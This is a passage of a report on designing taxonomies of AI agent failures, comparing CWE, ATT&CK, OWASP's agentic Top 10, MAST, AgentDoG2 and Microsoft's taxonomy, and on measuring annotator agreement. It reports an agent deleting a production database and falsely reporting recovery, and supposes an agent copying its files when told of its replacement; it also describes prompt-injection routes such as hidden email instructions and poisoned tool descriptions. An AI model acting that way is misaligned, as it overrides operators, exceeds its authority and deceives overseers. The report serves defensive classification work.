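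A grouping collects weaknesses that have something in common, such as the four AI-specific weaknesses in the AI view. MITRE called groupings "categories" until October 2026, when it changed the name because people kept confusing categories with classes. A class describes a mistake in general terms, and each weakness below it is a more specific form of that mistake. A grouping such as "Weaknesses found in AI products" doesn't describe a mistake, so it can include a missing permission check and a badly built prompt, which have little in common apart from where they occur.

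### Which entries analysts may use for real cases

Each CWE page has a label showing whether analysts may assign that entry to a vulnerability. An entry may be allowed, allowed with careful review of its notes, discouraged (analysts should not use it) or prohibited (they must not). Views and groupings are prohibited, which prevents the common mistake of assigning a grouping instead of a weakness. In MITRE's example, a search of the CWE site for "xss" (cross-site scripting) returns the weakness itself (CWE-79) first and a grouping for an old OWASP list second.

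MITRE wants analysts to use bases and variants whenever possible, because these are specific enough to act on. If a thousand vulnerabilities are all labeled "injection", a software company can't tell whether to replace its database library or ban eval. Analysts may use a class if no base or variant is accurate. If they find nothing suitable, MITRE asks them to report a possible gap in the list.

Analysts can easily neglect the condition that the lower entry be accurate. Suppose a CVE record says only that an attacker can run code through a product's chat window. An analyst who knows that the product uses Python might choose eval injection, because eval is a familiar problem in Python. The entry would look precise even though the analyst had guessed. If the program actually passed the text to the operating system, the right entry would be CWE-78, in a different part of the tree. Developers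 would then look for the wrong flaw, and researchers would miscount eval injections.

The wording of a report can lead an analyst to choose the wrong specific entry. MITRE gives the example of a record about an insecure direct object reference, a flaw that lets someone reach data by changing an identifier in a request. The record also describes an "unauthenticated attacker" gaining full administrator rights. An analyst who notices only the word "unauthenticated" might choose the entry for missing authentication (CWE-306), although the word describes the attacker's starting position rather than the flaw. Filing a case under too broad an entry loses information, but later researchers can still refine it. They have no reason to look again at a case filed under the wrong specific entry.

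An agent catalog should let analysts classify each failure at the lowest level that the evidence supports and record why they stopped there. If they often stop because no lower entry fits, the catalog needs new entries. Frequent stops because not enough is known suggest that companies keep poor logs.

### How ATT&CK added a second level

MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks, shows how uneven the entries in a flat list can become as it grows. MITRE first published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques, each belonging to one or more tactics (the attacker's short-term goals, such as stealing passwords). By early 2020 it had 266 techniques for company networks, and they varied widely in breadth. *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, by Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, contrasts DLL Search Order Hijacking, a single, narrowly defined trick, with Process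 Injection, which covered many ways of running code inside another program.

This made it hard to say how well a company had defended itself. If its tools detected only one way of injecting code into a process, it could still mark Process Injection as covered, just as it could for the much narrower technique. The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) adds that the list had become hard to display and that the purpose of some techniques was hard to understand.

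To address this, MITRE added sub-techniques, which describe specific ways of carrying out a technique. It released a test version in March 2020 and allowed about three months for feedback. The final version in July had 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques, according to MITRE. The top level shrank by 110 entries, while the whole catalog grew by 162.

MITRE turned some techniques into sub-techniques of broader ones. PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, moved under Command and Scripting Interpreter, which also covers Python and JavaScript. Process Injection stayed a technique and gained eleven sub-techniques. MITRE also created new general techniques, such as Phishing, to group scattered entries.

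Strom and colleagues explain several rules that an agent catalog could copy:

- Each sub-technique has exactly one parent. Some would have fitted under two, but the team thought multiple parents would be too hard to maintain.
- A technique doesn't need sub-techniques. Two-Factor Authentication Interception has none, because it has no natural divisions.
- Sub-techniques don't have to follow platforms. Separate entries for misused local, domain and default accounts on each of Windows, Mac and Linux would have repeated nearly the same text.
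- If a report is too vague to identify the sub-technique, analysts file it under the technique. They don't file the same example under both.

Strom and colleagues decide whether a new behavior needs its own entry partly by asking whether defenders would detect or prevent it differently. This is a good rule for agent failures too. An injected instruction in French and one in German don't need separate entries if the same defense stops both.

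The change created a lot of work for users. Red Canary, where Donohue and colleagues worked, had to review more than 1,000 detection rules and hundreds of tests. A script could update an entry if it had a single successor, but when MITRE had split a technique, a person had to read each rule and decide where it belonged. Donohue and colleagues found the result worthwhile because the review also exposed older inconsistencies. Still, it is probably less work to plan for a second level before other people build tools around the first.

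### A branch for agents that obey what they read

The branch below, an illustration written for this report, applies the same approach to an agent that acts on instructions in untrusted content. Its entries describe events because an analyst can usually observe these first.

| Level | Entry (author's illustration) | What it fixes | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Agent takes an action that nobody with authority requested or approved | Behavior: acting. Property: without authority | Analysts with little evidence |
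| Class | Agent follows an instruction from a source that has no authority over it | Behavior: following an instruction | Executive |
| Base | Agent follows an instruction inside content that it read as material for a task | Resource: task content such as emails, web pages and documents | Statistician |
| Variant | Coding agent follows an instruction in an issue on a code-hosting site | Technology: coding agents and issue trackers | Developer |

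The GitHub case fits all four levels, so an analyst would file it under the variant, and software could add it to the totals for the levels above it. The database deletion fits only the pillar, because no outside source gave the agent an instruction. A case in which an agent obeys a forged message from another agent fits the class but not the base, because the message arrived as an order rather than as material to read.

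An executive deciding whether to let agents work with customers' email needs to know how often agents take orders from strangers. Reporting failures by class provides that figure, and the executive can understand it without knowing what an issue tracker is. Reporting by pillar would be too broad because it would also count failures that agents caused on their own, which require different spending.

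The developer needs separate variants for coding agents and email assistants because the available defenses differ. Anyone can send an email, but a project can restrict who may open issues, or take away the agent's cloud credentials whenever the agent reads an issue from outside the team.

Variants are usually too narrow for a statistician. Suppose a company records twelve cases of the base in a year. Five involve email assistants, four coding agents and two browsing agents, and one has no surviving record of which product was involved. If the company replaces its email assistant the next year, the count for that variant may drop to zero even though agents in general obey injected text as often as before. The base total would still be comparable from year to year, at least if the company also recorded how much it used its agents. It also includes the twelfth case, which would otherwise be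 left out or assigned to a variant by guesswork.

Some cases have to stay at an even higher level. If an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address and the company kept no record of what the agent had read, the analyst knows that nobody requested the action but not what prompted it. The case belongs under the pillar, with "not enough is known" as the reason. The agent may have picked the wrong address, though a security team would probably find it natural to call the case prompt injection.

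### The OWASP agentic list by level and kind

OWASP's agentic Top 10 (ASI01 to ASI10) has no levels and doesn't state what kind of thing each entry is. The table below takes the entry names from the published list and the descriptions from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead. The last two columns are the report author's judgments. The levels are analogies, because MITRE defined them only for weaknesses.

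| Entry | What it covers | Kind | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker steers an agent toward other objectives | Event, with an attacker | Class |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Event | Pillar or class |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits more authority than it should have | Weakness, though the title names abuse | Class |
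| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent trusts outside components that can alter its behavior | Route of entry | Grouping |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code | Event, often a consequence of another entry | Base |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false content that steers later behavior | Attack | Base |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers can forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Weakness | Class |
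| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Consequence | None; a chain with no fixed links |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent's output too much and approve harmful actions | Attack on a person | Class |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts independently | Event | Pillar |

A single case can involve a route of entry, a weakness and a consequence. Sotiropoulos describes a group of security agents in which one mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the others trust its alert and shut down parts of the network. Suppose the false alert came from a poisoned tool the detection agent had loaded. The tool is the route of entry (ASI04). The other agents didn't check whether the alert made sense, which is a weakness (ASI07), and the shutdown is the consequence (ASI08). An analyst could justify any of these labels,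 and none is a special case of another.

An entry on cascading failures will almost always overlap with another entry. OWASP's *Cascading Failures*, a draft of ASI08, lists a hallucination, malicious input, a corrupted tool and compromised memory as possible starting points, and most of these have their own entries. SC Media reports that OWASP describes a cascade as the amplification of an initial defect. Sotiropoulos's slide on cascades explains how they happen in nearly the same words as the slide on memory poisoning, though this may be a copying error.

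OWASP still had good reason to include cascades (ASI08), which have their own defenses. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and dividing agents into segments, which reduce the damage whatever the original fault was. In an incident database, however, ASI08 would work better as a second label alongside the entry for the initial fault.

Other examples in the slides show the opposite problem, in which similar events get different numbers:

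- For ASI01, an email contains a hidden request to send out a conversation and its attachments, and an assistant obeys it while summarizing the thread.
- For ASI04, a GitHub tool returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials.
- For ASI05, a web page tells the agent Auto-GPT to download and run a script, and it does.

All three would belong to the same base in the illustrative branch because each agent obeyed text it had read while working. OWASP separates them by the attacker's aim, the route and the result. Someone counting how often agents obey injected text would have to add up parts of three entries, with no way to tell which parts.

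The broadest entries are the hardest to apply. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. Under OWASP's definitions, the incident could also be tool misuse, because the agent used a valid tool destructively, or privilege abuse, because it had more authority than it needed. "Rogue" also suggests a lasting change in the agent, and one destructive command and a false report about it aren't enough to establish that.

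### The case for a flat list

In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos says the Top 10 "focuses on practical, actionable guidance" (OWASP, 2025). OWASP didn't design it for counting incidents. A short list suits guidance because a developer can learn ten names in an afternoon, while few people will ever read the 956 weaknesses in CWE. The overlaps also do little harm in a design review, because a team that considers poisoned tools under both ASI01 and ASI04 only wastes a little time, which is better than missing them.

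A short list is also easier to adopt. The fintech foundation FINOS has put six of the ten entries by Sotiropoulos and colleagues on a reference page of its AI governance framework, without first having to agree on a tree of weaknesses. MITRE accepts part of this argument in its *CWE Cross-section*, a flat view that mixes bases, variants and a few classes at a level of detail that should suit most audiences.

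Building a hierarchy too early is also risky. Editors need cases to know where one entry should end and another begin. At launch, OWASP's leaders named a case for only six of their ten entries. MITRE had far more evidence and still had to relabel dozens of weaknesses in version 4.0. ATT&CK was useful for five years before it had a second level.

These are good arguments for publishing a flat list, but a flat list can still have a fuller catalog underneath it, as MITRE's Top 25 does. OWASP has some of the material for this in *Agentic AI Threats & Mitigations*, a more detailed taxonomy that Sotiropoulos and colleagues updated to match the Top 10. If analysts filed incidents under that taxonomy and OWASP published a mapping between the taxonomy's threats and the ten risks, the Top 10 could stay short and wouldn't have to serve as a filing system. Until then, anyone who uses the Top 10 to code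 incidents should at least record whether each label refers to a route, a weakness, an event or a consequence, and allow more than one label per case.

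## Testing whether different people classify a failure the same way

Two analysts may file the same case under different entries, even if every entry in the catalog describes the same kind of thing at a sensible level of detail. Editors can test for this by giving several people the same cases and comparing their labels. Several publishers of agent catalogs ran some version of this test in 2025 and 2026, but their figures often measure something narrower than a reader would assume.

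### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of cases that two people label alike, is partly luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the two people always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by assigning their labels at random in the same proportions.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write and repair security-sensitive code. Automatic checks flagged some of the agents' code as possibly insecure, and two researchers independently classified 35 of these cases as real failures, partial failures or false alarms. The published table of their judgments is small enough to work through by hand.

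| | Second: real | Second: partial | Second: false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: real | 19 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| First: partial | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| First: false alarm | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 9 | 35 |

The researchers agreed on 19 + 3 + 6 = 28 of the 35 cases, or 0.80. The first called 23 of the 35 real failures and the second 20, so if they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "real" in (23/35) × (20/35) = 0.376 of cases. The same calculation gives 0.020 for "partial" and 0.059 for "false alarm". These sum to a chance agreement of about 0.454, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.63. With only 35 cases, the margin of error on kappa is roughly ±0.24.

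When Bai and colleagues compared the researchers' labels with the type of failure included, raw agreement fell to 27 of 35, or 0.77. Kappa rose to 0.71, because chance agreement was only 0.20 with six possible labels instead of three. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to compare how consistently people apply a catalog of five entries and one of fifty.

Raw agreement can also be high when kappa is low. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, two reviewers checked 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4 percent, but kappa was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted nearly 97 percent of the diagrams, so they would have agreed on 93.6 percent by chance. The published rates imply that 23 diagrams were rejected by at least one reviewer, and only 10 of those by both. The same happens with a rare failure mode, because two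 analysts who hardly ever use a label will agree on almost every case even if they never apply it to the same one.

Kappa is undefined when both coders give every item the same label. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two people labeled 12 runs and neither marked a hallucination as the decisive problem. Observed and chance agreement were both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. The definition of "hallucination" therefore remains untested. For three or more coders, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance.

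### How to test a draft catalog

1. **Freeze the definitions.** If editors adjust the wording while people are coding, early and late labels follow different rules. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate agreement while coders are still inventing the labels, so the test has to wait for a complete draft.

2. **Sample the cases.** A small random sample covers the broad entries but misses rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used 26 specific labels for 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81 percent of the specific labels, and it took about 2,000 runs to find 99 percent. Editors should therefore add cases picked for the rare entries, some runs without a failure, and a few cases that seem to fit nowhere. Because the added cases change the chance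 agreement, the random part needs its own kappa.

3. **Have at least two people code every case alone.** They shouldn't see each other's labels or a machine's suggestions, and at least one of them should have had no part in writing the catalog. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) also has coders quote the message or tool call that supports each label, which makes later disagreements much easier to settle. Coders need separate options for "this did not happen" and "the record doesn't show whether it happened". Reviewers for *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that operate graphical programs, often disagreed over exactly that.

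4. **Calculate kappa for each entry as well as overall.** In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts coded 330 cases with an average kappa of 0.76. The figure was 0.88 for the suppression of a correct minority view but 0.65 for reasoning distorted by authority bias.

5. **Look at which labels people confuse.** Bai and colleagues' two coders disagreed on the category in 7 of 29 cases. In five of the seven, one coder saw a failure and the other saw none, so sharper definitions of the failure categories would have fixed two disagreements at most. A lopsided pattern points to a badly drawn boundary. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a language model that rechecked the labels agreed with 88 percent of those in one category but only 44 percent in the neighboring one.

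6. **Rewrite the definitions or merge entries.** A rule for the disputed boundary often works better than a longer definition. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, file a bad choice of tool under planning, but the right tool with malformed arguments under execution. Some disagreements will survive any rewriting. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats them as useful information, since a complicated run can support more than one diagnosis. If both coders can quote good evidence, the catalog should probably allow both labels.

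7. **Test again on fresh cases, ideally with new coders.** People who have just argued about a case will remember what they decided. Editors should keep the original labels along with the record of how they settled each dispute, because the original labels are the only evidence of how people coded before they talked.

### What the MAST study tested

MAST is the best-known catalog of agent failures built around such a test. An earlier version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five multi-agent systems and more than 150 tasks, and its four annotators identified 18 failure modes in four groups. The later paper used six annotators, covered seven systems and more than 200 tasks, and reduced the list to 14 modes in three groups.

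| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognizing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; derailing the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
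| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; verifying little or nothing; verifying incorrectly |

The team first read the traces (the full logs of each run) without a fixed list of failures, then alternated between labeling traces independently and revising the definitions. For the agreement test, three annotators labeled 15 traces and reached an average kappa of 0.88.

That is a high figure, but 15 traces are few for 14 modes, and some modes may have appeared only once or twice. The annotators had also spent the earlier rounds discussing what the definitions meant. The result shows that people who developed the definitions together could apply them consistently, but someone who has only the published text may classify the same failures differently.

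The team also had a language model label traces, so that others could use MAST on more runs than people could read. Its labels matched the experts' 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74 percent agreement, presumably because most modes are absent from most traces.

### How outsiders have used MAST

Other researchers have since applied MAST to their own systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, compared human labels with an automatic judge's on 40 failed runs. The main label matched in 35 runs overall, including all ten for two of the four setups but only seven of ten for the setup the paper proposes. Samples of ten are too small to tell whether that difference is real.

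*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's instructions for the judge but replaced the model with gpt-5-mini. This judge found specification or design failures in 88 percent of conversations, both before and after the paper's training. The kappa of 0.77 was measured with a different model, so the 88 percent may partly reflect a stricter judge. The comparison before and after training is more reliable than the 88 percent figure itself, at least if the judge applied the same standard to both.

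Users can also attach their own meaning to an entry. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents whose forecasts drifted to a midpoint as they sought consensus. The paper finds no clean match in MAST and chooses entry 2.4 as the closest, explaining it as "state desynchronization", although MAST's name for 2.4 is "information withholding". Someone who later counts cases by entry number would count this as a case of agents keeping facts from each other.

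MAST's coverage is also limited. Li and colleagues sampled 50 failures from software projects on GitHub and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. When they compared MAST with their own catalog type by type, the figure was 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 cases, a low kappa of 0.32, so the exact share is uncertain. Many of the missing failures, such as an external service that stops responding, are also outside MAST's scope. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart in Li and colleagues' catalog, and MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

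MAST's lead author has since argued that any fixed list will miss failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) uses software called AdaMAST to build a separate catalog for each agent system from that system's own traces. Catalogs for six subject areas had an average overlap of only 0.14, where 1 means identical lists. A general list would not include, for instance, a programming agent's choice of a greedy strategy for a problem that needs dynamic programming. But companies can't compare failure rates if each has its own catalog, and MAST did about as well as the tailored lists in some of the team's tests. A shared catalog with local entries beneath it would let companies compare failure rates and still record failures specific to their own systems.

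### Three studies of agent faults

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 software projects into 34 types and records the symptom and root cause of each fault separately. The paper reports three kappas, but none measures agreement on the 34 types. The first two measure whether two annotators agreed on which projects were really agentic AI. Kappa was 0.32 when they first labeled all the candidate projects and 0.83 when they labeled them again after discussing their disagreements, so the rise may partly reflect memory. The third kappa, 0.86, is for sorting projects into frameworks, applications, libraries and tools.

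For the fault types, two of the researchers worked through the cases in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle disputes. This is a sensible way to build a catalog, but it produces a consensus instead of a measure of agreement. The researchers also asked 145 developers how relevant each type was. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 84 percent said the catalog covered the faults they had encountered. The survey is good evidence that the catalog is useful, but it can't show whether two developers would put the same bug under the same type, because the developers only rated the types and didn't classify any bugs.

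Bai and colleagues tested their failure categories. They coded 170 "silent" failures, in which an agent's code passed the available functional tests but was still insecure. They assigned each case to the single mechanism most directly responsible for the insecurity, even if the code had several problems. The largest group was omission, where the agent left out a defense that the task called for. In inadequacy, the agent added a defense that an attacker could get around, and in introduction, it created a new vulnerability.

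Giving each case one label makes the shares add up to 100 percent, which simplifies the statistics, but coders have to decide which problem dominates. If an agent adds a weak filter and also writes a password into the code, the case could count as inadequacy or introduction. Shah and colleagues avoid some of these choices by using separate fields. Bai and colleagues' kappas of 0.63 to 0.71 cover only the three broad groups and the verdict on whether a case was a failure. They don't show how reliably people could apply the catalog's ten finer codes, two of which rest on a single case.

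Li and colleagues ran a harder test. In their pilot, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because the boundaries between types were unclear and annotators interpreted the narrower types differently. The team rewrote the rules and later had a second annotator label 150 GitHub failures and 80 failures from research papers. This annotator had practiced on other cases and could not see the existing labels. With 65 types to choose from, kappa was 0.65 for the GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from papers.

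| Study | What people classified | Cases in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 failure modes | 15 traces | Kappa 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | 65 failure types | 150 from GitHub, 80 from papers | Kappa 0.65 and 0.72 |
| Bai and colleagues | Verdict and three categories combined | 35 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Shah and colleagues | Whether a project is agentic AI | 47 projects | Kappa 0.32, then 0.83 |

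MAST has the highest kappa in the table, but a new user of a detailed catalog should probably expect agreement closer to the 0.65. Adjectives for these numbers don't help much because papers apply them inconsistently. Shah and colleagues call 0.32 "fair", while Li and colleagues call 0.3 to 0.4 "moderate".

### Why AgentDoG2 labels actions and not motives

AgentDoG is a family of small models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that use the record of an agent's run to classify the run as safe or unsafe. The November 2026 version, *AgentDoG2* (2026), keeps its predecessor's three separate fields for the source of risk (18 categories), the failure mode (21) and the kind of harm (11). Its annotators may assign a failure mode only on the basis of something the agent visibly did, such as submitting a tool call or making a statement, and may not infer a motive.

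Suppose an agent learns that its operator is about to replace it, and it copies its files to another server. One analyst might see an attempt at self-preservation and another a routine backup. They can't tell from the log which is right, but both can see that the agent submitted a copy command nobody had authorized. *AgentDoG2* has a failure mode for the unauthorized copy and records the replacement notice as the source of risk. The command counts as a failure even if a safeguard blocked it, because annotators record separately whether an action succeeded and whether it did harm.

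Annotators also need positive evidence before they attribute a failure to a cause inside the model, such as a reasoning error. They can't infer one just because they found no attacker.

Other studies suggest that this is a good rule. In *CUA-SWE*, reviewers agreed on all 32 runs about whether the agent had obtained the relevant information from the running program, but they agreed less about how well it had interpreted it. In *Grounded Deliberations*, two language models judged 360 robot runs and had 80 percent raw agreement on "wrong reasoning", but a kappa of only 0.17. People also find it hard to identify what caused a failure. The three annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Four experts for *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on whether agents had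 properly grounded what they told each other.

Labeling actions still requires judgment. An analyst can see that an agent deleted a database, but needs to know the company's rules to tell whether the deletion was allowed. Under *AgentDoG2*, the 2025 deletion during a code freeze could be labeled an unconfirmed action or a destructive change. Annotators are supposed to choose the most specific initial violation, which is probably destructive change. The agent's false report about recovery would be labeled as a different failure mode, distorted evidence of completion.

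*AgentDoG2* reports 92.7 percent agreement on failure modes between the labels before and after a human audit of 1,000 runs. Two annotators reviewed each run, a third handled disagreements, and together they changed 73 labels. The figure shows how many labels needed correction, but not how often the two annotators agreed before they consulted anyone. The developers also generated the runs around chosen combinations of risk and failure, which may make them easier to classify than real incidents.

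### Using language models to classify failures

Reading a long trace takes people hours, so teams increasingly give the job to language models. Agreement between models is easy to measure, but the labels they agree on may still be wrong. Before anyone uses an AdaMAST catalog, four language-model annotators label five new traces per round, discuss their answers and revise the catalog until their average kappa reaches 0.75. Cemri and colleagues accept that reaching this threshold shows only that annotators can apply the catalog consistently, so they also compared the models' labels with those of human experts on a public set of traces. Kappa was 0.682 with the AdaMAST catalog and 0.516 with the set's own hand-written categories.

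People can agree on a label and still be wrong. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labeled each of 536 failures, and a fourth then reviewed the traces and labels. The fourth removed one category from 16 cases where all three had assigned it.

Reviewers who look only at disagreements will miss mistakes that both annotators made. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), GPT-5.5 labeled failed runs and a second annotator checked a sample. People then reviewed the 105 disagreements. They sided with GPT-5.5 in 69, with the second annotator in 26 and with neither in six, and left four unresolved. This is a good record for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't cover the labels on which both annotators agreed.

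A model's suggestions may also influence the people checking it. On failures from GitHub, Li and colleagues' main annotator agreed more with a language model (kappa 0.81) than with a second human who worked blind (0.65). The team had used a model to propose candidate labels, which may explain part of the gap. On failures from research papers, both kappas were 0.72.

Anyone who uses a model to classify thousands of incidents, as OWASP did, should have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, and repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions change.

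### How the National Vulnerability Database checks CWE choices

Software security has an ongoing version of this test. CVE Numbering Authorities, the organizations that issue CVE numbers, can name the CWE weakness behind each vulnerability. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) makes its own choice of weakness and compares the two choices.

An NVD analyst reads the public description and its links, and picks the most specific entry that fits from NVD's simplified view of CWE. A second analyst reviews the choice. Software calculates the share of NVD's choices that the issuer matched over its last 40 vulnerabilities. An issuer below 70 percent has the lowest status, "Reference". It becomes a "Contributor" at 70 percent and a "Provider" at 95. NVD treats a Provider's data as equal to its own and may audit as few as one in ten of that issuer's submissions. Issuers normally have 30 days to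 improve before they lose a level, but NVD has suspended such demotions because of delays in its own analysis.

Under the matching rule, the issuer's choice can be narrower than NVD's but not broader. For example, if NVD chose out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and the issuer chose the narrower heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122), the answers match. NVD also leaves out cases in which its analysts found too little information or no suitable entry.

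The published rates show how much people can disagree even with a mature catalog. NVD's *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 09/19/2020* (2020) gives a match rate of 70.5 percent for CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The rate fell to 54.5 percent in NVD's *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 10/23/2020* (2020) and to 47.7 percent in its *CWE Statistics for CERT/CC as of 05/08/2021* (2021). In some mismatches, CERT/CC chose too broad an entry, such as exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) where NVD preferred observable discrepancy (CWE-203).

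These are old figures for one issuer, and they fluctuate because each is based on only 44 comparisons. Other scores are based on even fewer. NVD's *CWE Statistics for Black Lantern Security as of 02/18/2026* (2026) lists a score of 100 percent for the company, based on a single vulnerability.

The rates measure raw agreement, but correcting for chance would probably change them little because there are so many entries to choose from. A bigger problem is that NVD counts its own answer as correct. An issuer that wrote the software may know the faulty line of code, while NVD's analysts see only public information. A mismatch can therefore mean that the issuer misread CWE, that NVD misread it, or that the public description left out an important detail.

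Agent catalogs could still copy much of what NVD does. It tests the choices that users make in their ordinary work, keeps testing after publication, and lists individual mismatches, often with a reason. If many companies disagreed with the reference label on the same entry, the catalog's editors would know which definition to rewrite.

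## Admitting new entries and ranking them on evidence

Agreement tests check whether a definition is worded clearly enough for analysts to apply it the same way. Two analysts can agree perfectly on how to apply an entry for a failure that has never happened, so editors need other evidence that the failure is real, and more evidence still before they rank it above others.

### Foresight, expert judgment, red teaming and incident counts

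Before people use a technology widely, a catalog's maintainers can admit entries only on foresight, by reasoning from a system's design to the ways it could fail. Microsoft relied on foresight for part of its first taxonomy, as did OWASP for its first list of risks in language-model applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the list's risks were purely theoretical at the time. However, a plausible failure may turn out to be rare or easy to prevent.

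Expert review is slower than an expert vote but leaves more of a record. CWE-1461, which MITRE added in October 2026, covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the circuit built from them. A working group of 26 people, mostly from industry, government and universities, debated the entry's scope and its relation to existing entries, and refined its examples and guidance. An expert vote shows what practitioners worry about, but usually not why.

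A red-team finding shows that a skilled person can cause a failure in a real product, while an incident report shows that the failure happened in ordinary use. But people can report an incident only if they notice it, and they may not notice some failures. Microsoft found that detecting session context contamination, in which data planted early in a session biases later steps, requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems its red team tested did not do. An incident database would therefore probably contain few cases of it, however common it was.

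Agreement between two catalogs is weaker evidence if the same experts worked on both. Pete Bryan led Microsoft's first taxonomy and Daniel Jones contributed to it, and Microsoft reports that both also served on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic list. That list appeared in December 2025 with entries on goal hijacking, supply chains and communication between agents. Six months later, Microsoft added entries on closely related subjects. Both organizations may be right, but Microsoft's additions don't independently confirm OWASP's entries.

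### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented version 1.0 as grounded in "concrete and realistic failures", beginning with those the red team had found in the company's own agents. A year later, Microsoft described the same version again but listed interviews and threat modeling first and its "early operational experience" last. Neither account identifies which entries came from tests and which came from interviews.

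The labels in version 1.0 also don't show whether anyone had observed a failure. A failure counted as "novel" if people had not observed it in generative AI without agents, so a novel entry could describe something the red team had seen many times in agents or something nobody had seen anywhere.

Microsoft gives four reasons for publishing version 2.0 in June 2026. Open-source agent software had spread quickly, especially OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to tools. Agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved into production. The fourth reason was twelve months of red teaming. Microsoft says this operational data made the seven additions "compelling enough to include".

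The table lists the additions with the specific support in Microsoft's announcement. CWE's levels apply only by analogy.

| Addition | Kind of thing | Nearest level | Specific support in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Route: an outside component brings in instructions that change the agent's behavior | Class | 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace |
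| Goal hijacking | Event: the agent pursues another goal while appearing to do its task | Class | A gap in version 1.0, but no test result |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Event: one agent overstates its identity or permissions and another believes it | Base | No test result |
| Computer-use visual attack | Attack through what the agent sees on a screen | Variant | "Operational experience" |
| Session context contamination | Attack: early data biases later steps | Base | "Highly effective" in red teaming |
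| MCP / plugin abuse | Attacks on one family of protocols | Variant | 99 CVE records for MCP-related software in 2025 |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | Event: the agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Base | "A key enabler" of later attacks in red teaming |

Several of these entries overlap. Suppose an agent installs a tool from a public registry, and the tool's description contains instructions that turn the agent toward a different goal. This is supply chain compromise because the instructions came in with an outside component. It is also MCP abuse, because Microsoft lists poisoned tool descriptions under that entry, and goal hijacking, because the agent's goal changed. Visual attacks and contaminated sessions can also lead to goal hijacking.

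Microsoft added goal hijacking because version 1.0 of its catalog had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to do. That distinction is useful, but listing methods and results together loses it. Separate fields would let an analyst record both the method, such as a poisoned tool, and the result, such as a changed goal.

The entries also differ in how general they are. Goal hijacking could happen to any agent, whereas MCP abuse depends on particular protocols, and its entry may need rewriting when they change. This mix may be acceptable in a checklist for red teams, because testers need different skills to test a screen and a protocol. But in incident counts, the same cases would fit both broad and narrow entries.

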